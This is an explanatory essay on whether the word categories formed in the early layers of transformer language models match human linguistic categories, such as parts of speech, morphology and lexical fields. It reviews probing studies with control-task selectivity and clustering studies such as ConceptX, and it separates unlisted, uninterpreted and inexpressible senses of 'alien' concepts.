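# Are the Concepts in Early Transformer Layers Human or Alien?

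## Early layers, human categories and three meanings of "alien"

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, is a stack of similar processing stages called layers, each of which passes its results to the next. The model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The first few layers seem to sort these tokens, since tokens that share an ending, a grammatical role or a topic end up close together. People sort words too, into nouns and verbs, singulars and plurals, words for relatives and words for colours. How far the two sortings agree is an empirical question, and much of the confusion about it arises because researchers use terms such as "feature", "concept" and "alien" to mean different things.

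"Early layers" means the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that enter the first layer) plus roughly the first quarter of the layers. A quarter is eight of 32 layers in Meta's Llama-2-7B, 12 of 48 in OpenAI's GPT-2 XL and three of 12 in the base version of Google's BERT. Much of the evidence comes from these three models because anyone can download and inspect them, though they are old and small by 2026 standards.

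### One word through the first layers

Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, keeps frequent words whole and breaks up rare ones, and its splits depend little on how a word is built. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness" split into "un", "h" and "appiness". "Un" is a prefix, but the other two pieces are not units in any grammar of English.

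The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers it looks up in a table. "Appiness" gets the same embedding in every text, and nothing yet connects it with "un".

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which then works on each position separately. In a left-to-right model, a position can use information only from what came before it, so anything the model computes about the whole word has to collect at the word's last piece. Both parts add their output to a running list of numbers for each position, so after a few layers the list at "appiness" holds the original embedding plus several additions.

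Kaplan and colleagues observed this in Llama-2-7B. In layers 1 and 2, the last piece of a split word drew more heavily on the pieces before it than a whole-word token drew on its neighbours, and in the following layers it drew on them less. The feed-forward blocks then supplied the full word. For 85% of the words, one of the blocks added a vector that pointed to the full word some layers before it appeared in the running list. To check this, the researchers copied the running list at the last piece into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. With lists from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the original word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a list as an input. For 22.6% of the split words, no layer's list led the model to produce the word.

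Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, studied the same process by measuring how information about individual tokens is lost. They trained small classifiers to recover a token and its neighbours from the model's internal numbers. At the last token of a long word or a name, accuracy fell steeply in the early layers, as if assembling the word had overwritten its parts. Their example is "northeastern", which Llama-2-7B receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

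Dictionaries and grammars have no class for a word fragment like "ort". If a group of embeddings makes no sense to a linguist, the reason may be how the tokenizer splits words rather than a strange concept in the model. A few layers later, the items in the group are closer to whole words, so comparing them with human categories is fairer.

### Neurons, features and superposition

An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that part of the network produces for a token in context. A neuron is one unit in a feed-forward block, with one activation per token. According to *Neuropsychology of AI* (2024), GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, about 307,000 in all, and its layers work on lists of 1,600 numbers. Some early neurons are very simple. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a family of neurons, mostly in the first two layers, that each activate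 for one particular token.

Few neurons are that tidy, so researchers also look at directions. A list of 1,600 numbers is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and a feature is a direction in that space that stands for one property of the input, such as "plural". The further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions of a "property": any function of the input, any property that humans understand, or any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own neuron. It tentatively favours the third. The second would rule out alien features by definition, and the paper objects to it because a network might detect something real that people do not understand yet, such as a chemical structure that helps to predict how proteins fold.

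Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The first feature adds 1 when present and the second subtracts 1. The sign of h then shows which feature is present, unless both are, in which case they cancel to 0 as if neither were. If each feature appears independently on one token in a hundred, both appear together on only one token in 10,000, so rare features can share a dimension with little error. A purely linear readout of h does much worse and never accounts for more than half the variance of either feature. So when a linear probe (a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from activations) gives a poor result, the information may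 still be there. Superposition is also the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated properties. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Each of these categories is familiar to people, and the neuron looks strange only because it responds to several of them.

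A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo the packing. It takes an activation list from the first network and rewrites it as a sum of features from a learned dictionary. The dictionary can have many thousands of features, far more than the list has dimensions, but training pushes the autoencoder to use only a handful for any one token while still reproducing the original list closely. Nobody specifies the features in advance. Afterwards people, or another language model, read the texts in which a feature is active and try to describe what they share. Shi and colleagues warn that a good description does not prove that the original network uses the feature.

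### How people sort words

The most familiar human classes are the parts of speech, such as noun, verb and adjective, but there is no single official list of them. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) uses 44 tags, which separate singular from plural nouns, and then merges them into nine. A network's groupings could match the nine tags without matching the 44.

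A lexical field is a set of words that cover one area of meaning, such as family relations or ways of moving. In its summary of earlier work on GPT-2 XL, *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) uses the term for neurons that respond to any token from one such field.

Morphology, the internal structure of words, is trickier because the term covers both word form, meaning the actual letters of a prefix or suffix, and grammatical class, such as tense, number or part of speech. "Buses" has the plural ending and is plural, "children" is plural without the -s, and "bus" ends in -s but is singular. A model that groups "children" with "buses" and leaves out "bus" is therefore grouping by number. Dalvi and colleagues contrast the suffix "ful", which turns a noun into an adjective, with the letter string "ome", which has no grammatical function, so a model that groups words by "ome" is using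 only their spelling. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* attributes word-level morphology to the initial layers and tense to later ones. That claim is coherent if "morphology" means word form, but close to a contradiction if it means grammatical class.

Researchers often test for meaning using two existing word lists. WordNet is a lexical database of English with classes such as persons, food and plants. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is from psychology and has classes such as affect, work and space. Dalvi and colleagues found groups of words in the lower layers of BERT that matched these lists, including words for family relations and for directions in space.

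They also supplied a working definition that suits the whole subject. A concept is "a group of words that are meaningful", in the sense that some linguistic relation holds the group together. This is broad enough to include names of ice-hockey teams, first-person singular verbs and words that begin with "anti". A group is "uninterpretable" if a human cannot identify any relation behind it. The researchers allowed that BERT might learn relations between words that people cannot comprehend, but under this definition any group based on such a relation would be counted among the uninterpretable ones.

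### Category systems that do not pair up

Suppose a person sorts eight words by lexical field, putting *aunt, aunts, uncle, uncles* under kinship and *lake, lakes, river, rivers* under water. A network then sorts the same eight words. The comparison has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | The network's groups | Relation to the human classes |
|---|---|---|
| Same members | aunt, aunts, uncle, uncles / lake, lakes, river, rivers | Each group has an exact counterpart |
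| Split | aunt, aunts / uncle, uncles / lake, lakes, river, rivers | Two groups divide up kinship |
| Merged | all eight words together | One group contains both classes |
| Cross-cutting | aunt, uncle, lake, river / aunts, uncles, lakes, rivers | Each group takes half of each class |

Two category systems are isomorphic if their categories pair off one to one, with the same members and the same relations between categories, and non-isomorphic otherwise. Only the first row of the table can describe isomorphic systems, and even there the relations might differ. For example, most people would place kinship words near job titles, since both are about people, but a network with exactly the same groups might place kinship words nearer to lakes.

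In the cross-cutting row, the network has sorted by grammatical number, which is as human a category as kinship, even though this row looks like the most drastic disagreement. Being non-isomorphic to one human system is therefore weak evidence of anything alien, because human systems are also non-isomorphic to each other. Russian requires speakers to choose between *goluboy* (lighter blue) and *siniy* (darker blue) where English has one broad word, which is a case of splitting, and English and Korean divide motion along different lines. Both examples come from *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026).

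Dalvi and colleagues counted a group as matching a human label if at least 90% of its tokens carried that label. Under this rule, the split in the table counts as a match, since every word in *aunt, aunts* is a kinship word, while the merged and cross-cutting groups fail with 50% each. A network can therefore have a high match rate on this measure even if it draws far finer distinctions than the human list does.

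Two categories can also have the same members but different rules. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Freiesleben (2023) distinguishes defining a concept by the things it applies to from defining it by the properties a thing must have. In the table, "plural" and "ends in -s" pick out the same four words. To find out which rule the network has learned, we need a word like "children", which is plural but doesn't end in -s.

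### Three senses of "alien"

A category inside a model can be called "alien" in three different senses. People also call AI systems alien for reasons that have little to do with word categories, such as superhuman ability or inscrutable goals.

In the weakest sense, a category is alien if it is missing from the researchers' list of labels, though "unlisted" would be a better word. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022) reports that between 27.6% and 56.4% of word groups, depending on the model, matched no label, but that combinations of up to three existing labels explain most of these groups. One such group mixed geopolitical entities with their adjectives. The list had no label for that mixture, but an English speaker would easily see why "France" and "French" belong together.

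A category can also be alien in the sense that people inspect it and fail to understand it. Dalvi and colleagues call such categories "uninterpretable", but *uninterpreted* would be safer because the judgment depends on who looks and what they are shown. Their three annotators saw the words and the sentences they came from. Freiesleben, by contrast, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. Even if three annotators fail to see a pattern, a phonetician, a crossword setter or a speaker of another language might recognize it at once.

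In the strongest sense, which Pierucci and colleagues have in mind, an alien category is *inexpressible* because no adequate human concept exists for it. They write M for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H for those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The alien distinctions are the remainder, M \ H. Researchers might know where such a representation is, when it is active and what changes when they alter it, but still be unable to say what it is about. Pierucci and colleagues consider it an open empirical question whether trained models contain any.

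A large share of unmatched groups shows only that the list of categories was too short or too coarse. That is evidence that the groups are alien in the first sense, unlisted, but it is often taken as evidence for the third, inexpressible. To show that a category is inexpressible, researchers would have to show that people examined it and could not describe it, and that they failed because of the available human concepts rather than a lack of effort, expertise or examples.

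There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Training a probe requires human labels, and as Pierucci and colleagues point out, researchers commonly judge even unsupervised methods by whether people can give the results a readable label. Such searches will mostly find familiar categories, whatever else the model contains.

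## Probing: reading known linguistic categories out of early layers

If a probe can pick out past-tense verbs using only the numbers in layer 2, layer 2 contains information about past tense in some form. The familiar claims about which layers handle grammar and which handle meaning come largely from experiments like this.

### Past tense from layer 2

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) describe a method we can use to test whether layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, distinguishes past-tense verbs. They run sentences annotated by linguists through the model and save the layer's 4,096 numbers at the word of interest, or at its last piece if the tokenizer splits it. Each English word has one of eight labels: singular or plural for nouns; base form, third person or past for verbs; and positive, comparative or superlative for adjectives. The model's weights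 stay fixed while a probe is trained to predict these labels from the saved numbers, so the training cannot push the categories into the model.

The simplest probe is linear. For each label, it multiplies the activations by 4,096 weights, one per activation, and adds up the results. It then chooses the label with the highest total. To find the weights, we stack the training activations in a matrix X, with one row per word, and the labels in a matrix Y, with a 1 in the column of the correct label and 0 elsewhere. The weights are W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small penalty on large weights. We score the probe by its accuracy on word occurrences left out of training. Repeating this for every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

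The score should be compared with what a probe would get by giving every word the same label. Singular nouns make up 36% of the English words, so labelling every word "singular" would score 36%. If the task were only to detect past tense, labelling every word "not past tense" would score about 90%. Averaged over all layers, Li and Subramani's linear probes labelled between 94% and 97% of past-tense forms correctly, depending on the model.

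### Surface low, syntax in the middle, meaning high

The standard picture of the layers predates most of the models people now apply it to. *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, by Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), describes probes of translation systems built from LSTMs, an earlier type of network that processes a sentence word by word. The part that processed the source sentence had two layers. For Arabic, German, French and Czech, part-of-speech probes did better on layer 1 than on layer 2, although adding the second layer improved the translations. Belinkov and colleagues inferred that lower layers represent word structure and higher layers focus more on meaning. They had measured the first part of this, but the second was a guess from the translation scores, since none of the probes tested meaning.

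Their work also shows how much a network can learn about a word's grammatical class from its form. When the Arabic system built its word vectors from letters instead of looking up whole words, part-of-speech accuracy rose by 14.3 percentage points, and by 37.6 points on words missing from the training data. Arabic writes the definite article as a prefix and marks many plurals with suffixes, so the spelling reveals these categories.

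In 2019 Jawahar and colleagues ran ten probing tasks on the 12-layer BERT-base. They placed surface features such as sentence length in the lower layers, syntactic features such as parse tree depth in the middle layers, and semantic features in the top layers. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) points out that the placement of semantic features is surprising, because only one semantic task peaked at the final layer, while three others peaked around the middle and then got considerably worse. The conclusion also depends on which features are classed as semantic. According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), Jawahar and colleagues classed tense as semantic, whereas Li and Subramani class it as inflection. The same property can therefore be used in one paper as evidence that upper layers encode meaning, and in another as evidence that all layers encode grammar.

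In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) probed the 24-layer BERT-large with a method meant to account for information spread over several layers. Their first probe had access only to the embeddings, and each later probe had access to one more layer. The improvement from each added layer shows where new information becomes available. On average, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The title refers to older language software, which ran its processing steps in much the same order.

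Results vary around these averages, both between tasks and between sentences. For many tasks the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, which Tenney and colleagues attribute to easy cases that shallow statistics can resolve. Parts of speech are the extreme example, with 89% of the tags already correct at the embeddings, before any layer had used the context. Two of the semantic tasks kept improving across nearly all the layers, so in this experiment meaning is spread across the layers rather than stored at the top. Individual sentences can also depart from the usual order. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place and switched to "organisation", meaning the sports team, only after they had identified Toronto as the thing being smoked.

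The result is different for word meaning outside any sentence. In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) used 12-layer BERT models for six languages and built a single vector for each word. In one test, which needs no trained classifier, they checked whether pairs of words that people rate as similar also have similar vectors. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.561 for vectors averaged over the embeddings and layers 1 to 6, and 0.218 for the top six layers. Matching words to their translations gave the same pattern, with scores of 0.432 for the lower layers and 0.230 for the top six.

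These findings are compatible if they concern different kinds of meaning. The closeness of "aunt" to "uncle" is a fact about the words in general, and seems to be easiest to read in the lower half of BERT. What "toronto" refers to in a particular sentence depends on the other words, and takes more layers to work out. Lexical fields are of the first kind, so the slogan that meaning is found in the upper layers gives no reason to expect them to be missing from early ones. I would not call the matter settled, though. A result for the lower half of a model may not hold for its first quarter, and *A Primer in BERTology* also cites work in which relations from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, were hardest to recover in the early layers and became easier towards the top.

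### What if the probe has learned the category itself?

The 89% for parts of speech, like all of these scores, may partly reflect memorization by the probe. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the word "walk" as an example. A probe can memorize that the embedding for "walk" goes with the label "verb", and it would then label the word correctly even if the model had never grouped "walk" with other verbs. This is a particular risk in early layers because the identity of each word is so easy to read there.

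Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure the problem. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. "Aunt" might become a preposition and "river" a past-tense verb. Since the tags have nothing to do with language, a probe can reproduce them only by memorizing words one at a time. Hewitt and Liang then defined

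selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

They tested it on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its accuracy on the real tags is poor evidence about ELMo, because the probe could have learned almost any labelling of those words.

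Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. ELMo's first layer beat its second on accuracy (97.2% to 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points to 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can read word identity more easily from the first layer. If so, accuracy alone overstates how well early layers represent linguistic categories, and the older layer-by-layer curves somewhat overstate it too.

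The measure has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unnatural because they always give a word the same random tag, whereas a real word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The ideal solver of a control task is therefore a pure memorizer. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompts scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, so that memorizing makes the encoding longer. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents control tasks as the baseline for probe accuracy.

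### Inflection and word identity in newer models

Li and Subramani applied both measures to 25 models, from BERT-base to Llama-3.1-8B. They probed for the eight inflection labels and for the lexeme, which is the dictionary form of a word ("walk" for "walked"). The table shows their linear-probe results for English inflection at the embeddings and a quarter of the way through each model, with accuracy in per cent and selectivity in percentage points.

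| Model (layers) | Numbers per token | Accuracy, embeddings | Accuracy, 25% depth | Selectivity, embeddings | Selectivity, 25% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (12) | 768 | 93.4 | 97.1 | 34.8 | 48.6 |
| GPT-2 XL (48) | 1,600 | 92.9 | 97.4 | 28.9 | 48.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B (26) | 2,304 | 93.6 | 97.4 | 13.1 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 4,096 | 91.2 | 97.1 | 4.1 | 51.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B (32) | 4,096 | 94.2 | 98.2 | 1.7 | 34.7 |

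Probe accuracy for inflection is high from the start and hardly changes, so selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random labels, is more informative. At Llama's embeddings, the probe scored 91.2% on the real labels and about 87% on random ones (accuracy minus selectivity). At a quarter depth (layer 8), it scored 97.1% on the real labels and about 46% on random ones. We would expect this widening gap if the early layers organize words partly by grammar, although some of the change may just be that individual words become harder to identify.

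A linear probe has one weight per label for each number in the embedding, so a longer embedding gives it more room to memorize. The low selectivity at the larger models' embeddings therefore does not mean that those embeddings contain less grammar than BERT's.

Lexeme accuracy, by contrast, fell with depth, from 86.4% at the embeddings to 74.9% at the last layer in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 85.8% to 50.7% in BERT-base. Selectivity stayed below 20 points at all the depths Li and Subramani tabulate for English, and they conclude that surface correlations explain most of the high early accuracy. That may be right, but the test was almost bound to give low selectivity, because their English data has only about 1.5 word forms per lexeme (11,720 forms for 7,848 lexemes), so learning the lexemes is nearly the same task as memorizing the forms. In Chinese, with 11,237 forms for 11,184 lexemes, selectivity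 is practically zero at every depth.

Selectivity also cannot separate word form from grammatical class. A probe that relies on whatever "walked" and "jumped" share could be using the ending -ed or the past tense, and Li and Subramani acknowledge that they did not test cases where form and function do not match. Verbs like "went" and "put", which form the past tense without -ed, would be good first tests.

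The contribution of early layers is easier to see in languages with richer morphology. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer multilingual model from Alibaba, the inflection probe's score on Turkish rose from 71.8% at the embeddings to 91.7% at layer 7, a quarter of the way through the model. On German it rose from 74.4% to 94.9%. A 12-layer model trained only on Turkish already scored 90.7% at its embeddings. Tokenization probably explains much of this gap, because a multilingual vocabulary has less room for whole Turkish words, and at the embeddings the probe has access only to a word's last piece. By layer 7, Qwen could have combined information from all the pieces.

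*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) compares XLM-R, a multilingual model that reads tokens, with models that read text as images, on languages including Turkish and Arabic. Probes for grammatical person and for the number of morphological tags on a word were already highly accurate in XLM-R's early layers. In the image-based models, accuracy started low and improved with depth, because the early layers are doing visual processing. Grammatical information is therefore not readable from the early layers of every language model, and in token-based models the tokenizer does some of the processing before the first layer.

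### Only the categories one looks for

An eight-label probe reads at most eight directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations. Whatever the model represents in the rest of that space doesn't affect the probe's score, so even many successful probes are not evidence that the model lacks alien categories.

A probe's success also doesn't show that the model sorts words by the category being probed. A linear probe could recover the random labels from Llama's embeddings about 87% of the time, even though those labels were made up after the model was trained. At a quarter depth, probes recover human categories much better than random ones. This is evidence that the human categories are present, but something else may mainly decide which words end up close together.

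*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports such a case. In six models ranging from 135 million to 671 billion parameters, the embeddings closest to each other belonged to typographic variants rather than morphologically related words. The first two layers of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model did not produce strict morphological clusters either, though the paper cautions that larger models might. Yet Li and Subramani's probe scored 93.9% on inflection at the embeddings of a GPT-2 model of the same size. Both results can be correct because a probe can ignore dimensions that don't help separate its labels, while the distance between two words depends on every dimension.

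Tenney and colleagues also note that finding a pattern with their method does not show how the model uses it. Li and Subramani altered the activations, for example by adding the average difference between past-tense and -ing forms. In most models, the probe then changed its answer at least 98% of the time. But they measured the probe's response, not what the model went on to write. Even a change in the writing would only be evidence about a category the researchers had picked beforehand. Finding out which groups the model itself forms requires clustering its activations without labels and then comparing the clusters with human categories.

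## Clustering: comparing a model's own word groups with human categories

Dalvi and colleagues clustered the activations of BERT-base layer by layer and only then compared the clusters with human labels. The same six researchers turned the method into a framework called ConceptX, which *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* applies to seven 12-layer models.

### From news sentences to 1,000 clusters

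Both studies run 250,000 sentences of news text through a model and save a list of numbers for each word at each layer. If the tokenizer splits a word, Dalvi and colleagues average the lists of its pieces. Both studies then discard most of the data, because the clustering algorithm compares every list with every other, and comparing 200,000 lists takes about 400 gigabytes of memory. Dalvi and colleagues keep about 210,000 word occurrences and leave out closed-class words, such as pronouns and prepositions. ConceptX uses 25,000 different words with ten occurrences each.

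The algorithm starts with every occurrence in a cluster of its own and merges clusters two at a time. Under Ward's criterion, it always chooses the merger that adds least to the total squared distance between the members and the centre of their cluster. If clusters A and B have n_A and n_B members and centres m_A and m_B, merging them adds

Δ = (n_A × n_B) / (n_A + n_B) × ‖m_A − m_B‖².

Merging two single words that lie one unit apart adds 0.5, while merging two clusters of 100 words whose centres are equally far apart adds 50. The criterion therefore tends to produce compact clusters of similar size, even if the model's own groups have a different shape, as they may well do. Dalvi and colleagues got inaccurate results when they sorted new words by the nearest cluster centre, and they attributed this to irregularly shaped clusters.

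The researchers set the number of clusters at 1,000 by hand, so it does not measure how many concepts BERT has. They tried two standard methods for finding the best number, but one kept favouring more clusters, many with fewer than five words, and the other favoured ten. The layer trends looked much the same with 600 clusters.

### When a cluster counts as a match

Suppose the algorithm produces this cluster of 20 words: *aunt, aunts, uncle, uncles, cousin, cousins, nephew, nephews, niece, nieces, mother, father, sister, brother, daughter, son, grandmother, grandfather, widow, adopted*. A person would call these family words. Under the researchers' 90% rule, the cluster matches a human label only if at least 18 of the 20 words have that label.

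| Human label | Words in the cluster with the label | Share | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular noun | 14 | 70% | No |
| Plural noun | 5 | 25% | No |
| Noun of any kind | 19 | 95% | Yes |
| Person (WordNet) | 19 | 95% | Yes |
| Ends in -er | 7 | 35% | No |

A cluster needs only one match to count as human, and this one has its match in WordNet. If the researchers had used only a fine-grained list of parts of speech, it would have counted as unmatched. The test also doesn't show that the cluster is about families, because the matching label is the much broader "person".

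The formula printed in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* instead divides the number of words that the cluster and the human category share by J, the number of words in the *human category*. If the data contained 2,000 words for persons, the cluster above would score 19/2,000, or about 1%, and fail.

The researchers almost certainly divided by the size of the cluster. Dalvi and colleagues describe the rule as 90% of "the cluster's tokens", and in an example from an appendix to the ConceptX paper, a two-word cluster of "good" and "great" would match "adjective" because more than 90% of the words *in the cluster* are adjectives. The published results also rule out the printed version. There are 48 part-of-speech tags, and two clusters can't both contain 90% of the plural nouns unless they share most of those nouns. The printed rule would therefore give at most about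 48 matches per 1,000 clusters, or 5%, but the reported part-of-speech match is 13% to 26%.

Dividing by the size of the cluster makes it too easy for small clusters to pass. If 60% of the words in the data were nouns, two words picked at random would both be nouns 36% of the time. This problem is one reason the researchers avoided settings that produce many tiny clusters.

### How many clusters match

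ConceptX compares the clusters with letter strings, suffixes, capitalization, parts of speech, semantic tags, two kinds of syntactic tag, WordNet and LIWC. The table shows averages over all layers of each model, so no figure is specific to early layers. For the coarse labels, the researchers merged related tags, such as all the verb tags into "verb". The last column gives the share of all clusters that reach 90% only if two or three part-of-speech tags are counted together.

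| Model | Match, fine labels | Match, coarse labels | No match, fine labels | Needs two or three part-of-speech tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 43.6% | 55.3% | 56.4% | 21% |
| BERT-cased | 47.2% | 61.5% | 52.8% | 25% |
| RoBERTa | 50.1% | 62.9% | 49.9% | 24% |
| BERT-uncased | 50.4% | 63.6% | 49.6% | 25% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% | 64.0% | 48.4% | 28% |
| mBERT | 66.0% | 77.7% | 34.0% | 34% |
| XLM-R | 72.4% | 81.0% | 27.6% | 41% |

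The two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, rank as the most human. The researchers suggest that training on many languages forces a model to learn more about grammar, and mBERT has the highest part-of-speech match, at 26%. But matches with letter strings also count, and up to 48% of clusters had one. Suffix matches ranged from 1% in BERT-cased to 25% in XLM-R. Multilingual vocabularies contain many small pieces and split English words more, which produces more clusters of words that share a piece. XLM-R's 72.4% is therefore poor evidence that its categories are more human than BERT's.

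The percentages also depend heavily on the set-up, though the layer trends seem more stable. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) clustered the same cased BERT model on sentences from a sentiment dataset, using 600 clusters and a stricter threshold of 95%. They found that 27.3% of BERT's clusters matched the "chunking" tags, which mark where a word stands in a phrase, compared with at most 7% for any model in ConceptX.

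The same work includes a check on the method. In ordinary BERT, at most 23% of the clusters in any layer matched a part of speech. After Durrani and colleagues trained BERT further on part-of-speech tagging, the figure rose to about 84% in its upper layers. Clustering can therefore detect when a model organizes words by part of speech, so the modest match in ordinary BERT reflects how that model groups words.

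### What the unmatched clusters contain

Besides the group that mixes countries with their adjectives, *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* shows two other unmatched clusters, one of verbs for mental processes and one of past, present and -ing forms of verbs with similar meanings. Dalvi and colleagues add a cluster of singular and plural words for food and plants, and one of compound words. None of these is hard to understand. They don't match the human categories because the tags separate words that the model groups together, or because the list had no category for compound words. Dalvi and colleagues also show a cluster in which they could find no relation at all, but they don't say how many such clusters there were.

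The ConceptX figures don't fully support the researchers' claim that combinations of up to three labels explain most of these clusters. They cover only part-of-speech tags, and they describe all clusters rather than just the unmatched ones. In BERT-cased, 13% of clusters need one tag and another 25% need two or three. Even if that entire 25% were among the 52.8% of clusters that matched nothing, combining tags would explain fewer than half of the unmatched clusters. In XLNet, where 56.4% of clusters were unmatched, combining tags could explain at most 21 of those percentage points. Only in the multilingual models could it explain all the unmatched clusters. Combinations with other labels, such as a part of speech plus a WordNet class, might explain many more, but the paper gives no count for those.

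A cluster can also match a combination of three common tags by chance much more easily than it can match a single tag. With 48 tags there are 17,296 possible sets of three, and the researchers choose the set after they have seen the cluster. Suppose the three most common tags together cover 80% of the words in the data. If we draw 20 words at random, there is about a one-in-five chance that at least 18 of them carry one of those tags. For a single tag that covers 40% of the words, the chance is about five in a million. A fair test would run the same search on random clusters of the same sizes and count only the matches beyond the number found there.

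The coarse labels are better evidence, because grammarians had grouped the verb tags under "verb" long before anyone clustered BERT. With these labels, between 19.0% and 44.7% of clusters remain unmatched. The unmatched clusters still include some that a thesaurus would put under one heading, such as verbs for mental processes, and might include others that nobody could name.

Researchers can also combine a model's own dimensions. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) finds that many of the most important dimensions along which a model's word representations vary make no sense individually. One, for example, divides the words into two broad halves that are difficult to interpret. When the researchers sort words by their signs on several dimensions at once, finer groups appear, and with enough dimensions, past, present and -ing verb forms separate. They find readable groups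 in GPT-2's word embeddings too. Ten dimensions give up to 1,024 groups, so a few good examples don't show that most groups are readable. But the result makes it plausible that a model's unfamiliar basic dimensions can produce ordinary word groups.

### What the early layers group together

In BERT's embedding layer, clusters are most often based on shared letter strings, and such clusters become steadily less common in later layers. One cluster in layer 2 of 12 consists of words that contain "ace". Like words that contain "ome", these are a strange category to a linguist but very easy to describe, so the category isn't alien in the sense of being impossible to express.

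It may not be entirely the model's category either. Suppose the tokenizer splits two words into two pieces each, and both words end with the piece "ome". When researchers average the pieces, the shared piece contributes half of each word's embedding, so the two words will lie close together even before the model has processed them. Dalvi and colleagues attribute these clusters to how the tokenizer splits words, but their averaging probably adds to the effect.

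Clusters match suffixes best in the lower-middle layers of BERT, while in RoBERTa and XLNet the match declines from the start. Clusters that match parts of speech, semantic tags and syntactic tags are rare in the lower layers and most common higher up, around layers 8 to 10 in ConceptX. In ALBERT, however, the matches change little from layer to layer, presumably because all its layers share the same weights.

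Morphology appears in both the lower and the higher layers in these trends, because the researchers count suffixes as "lexical" and parts of speech as "morphology". The ending -ed therefore belongs to the lower layers and the past tense to the higher ones. Suppose a cluster contains "walked", "jumped" and similar words, and 60% of the occurrences are past tense ("she walked") while 40% are past participles ("she has walked"). The cluster matches a suffix, because all the words end in -ed. It matches neither fine-grained verb tag, because neither covers 90% of the occurrences, but it would match the coarse label "verb". Whether such a cluster shows that early layers represent morphology depends on which label we look at.

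The example also suggests why clusters in the early layers match parts of speech so badly. A word's tag depends on its sentence, and in the first layers the model has hardly used the sentence yet. All ten occurrences of "walked" have nearly the same activations there, so they end up in one cluster whatever their tags. WordNet and LIWC give a word the same label everywhere, which the ConceptX researchers cite as the reason these lists match best in the lowest layers. Part of the shift from word lists to grammar in higher layers therefore reflects a difference between the two kinds of labels. This also helps to reconcile the clusters with the probing results, in which parts of speech were already easy to read from the embeddings.

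The clearest human categories in early layers are lexical fields, or groups of words about one subject. Besides the clusters for family relations and directions in space, Dalvi and colleagues report clusters for biological words and for people in layer 1, for emotion and space in layer 2, and for work in layer 3. These three layers are the first quarter of BERT-base. Averaged over all layers, 11% to 21% of clusters in the ConceptX models matched a WordNet class, and 5% to 16% matched a LIWC class. Multilingual models have fewer of these clusters. In mBERT, at most 65 clusters in any layer matched LIWC, compared with 186 in BERT-uncased.

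An early cluster can also group words by grammar regardless of their meaning. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, examined a RoBERTa model trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Their example cluster from layer 0 of 12 contains comparative and superlative adjectives, both positive and negative. Their example from layer 6 contains negative adjectives and adverbs. The layer 0 cluster matches a standard category in English grammar, though it would puzzle a reader who expected the words to be grouped by sentiment.

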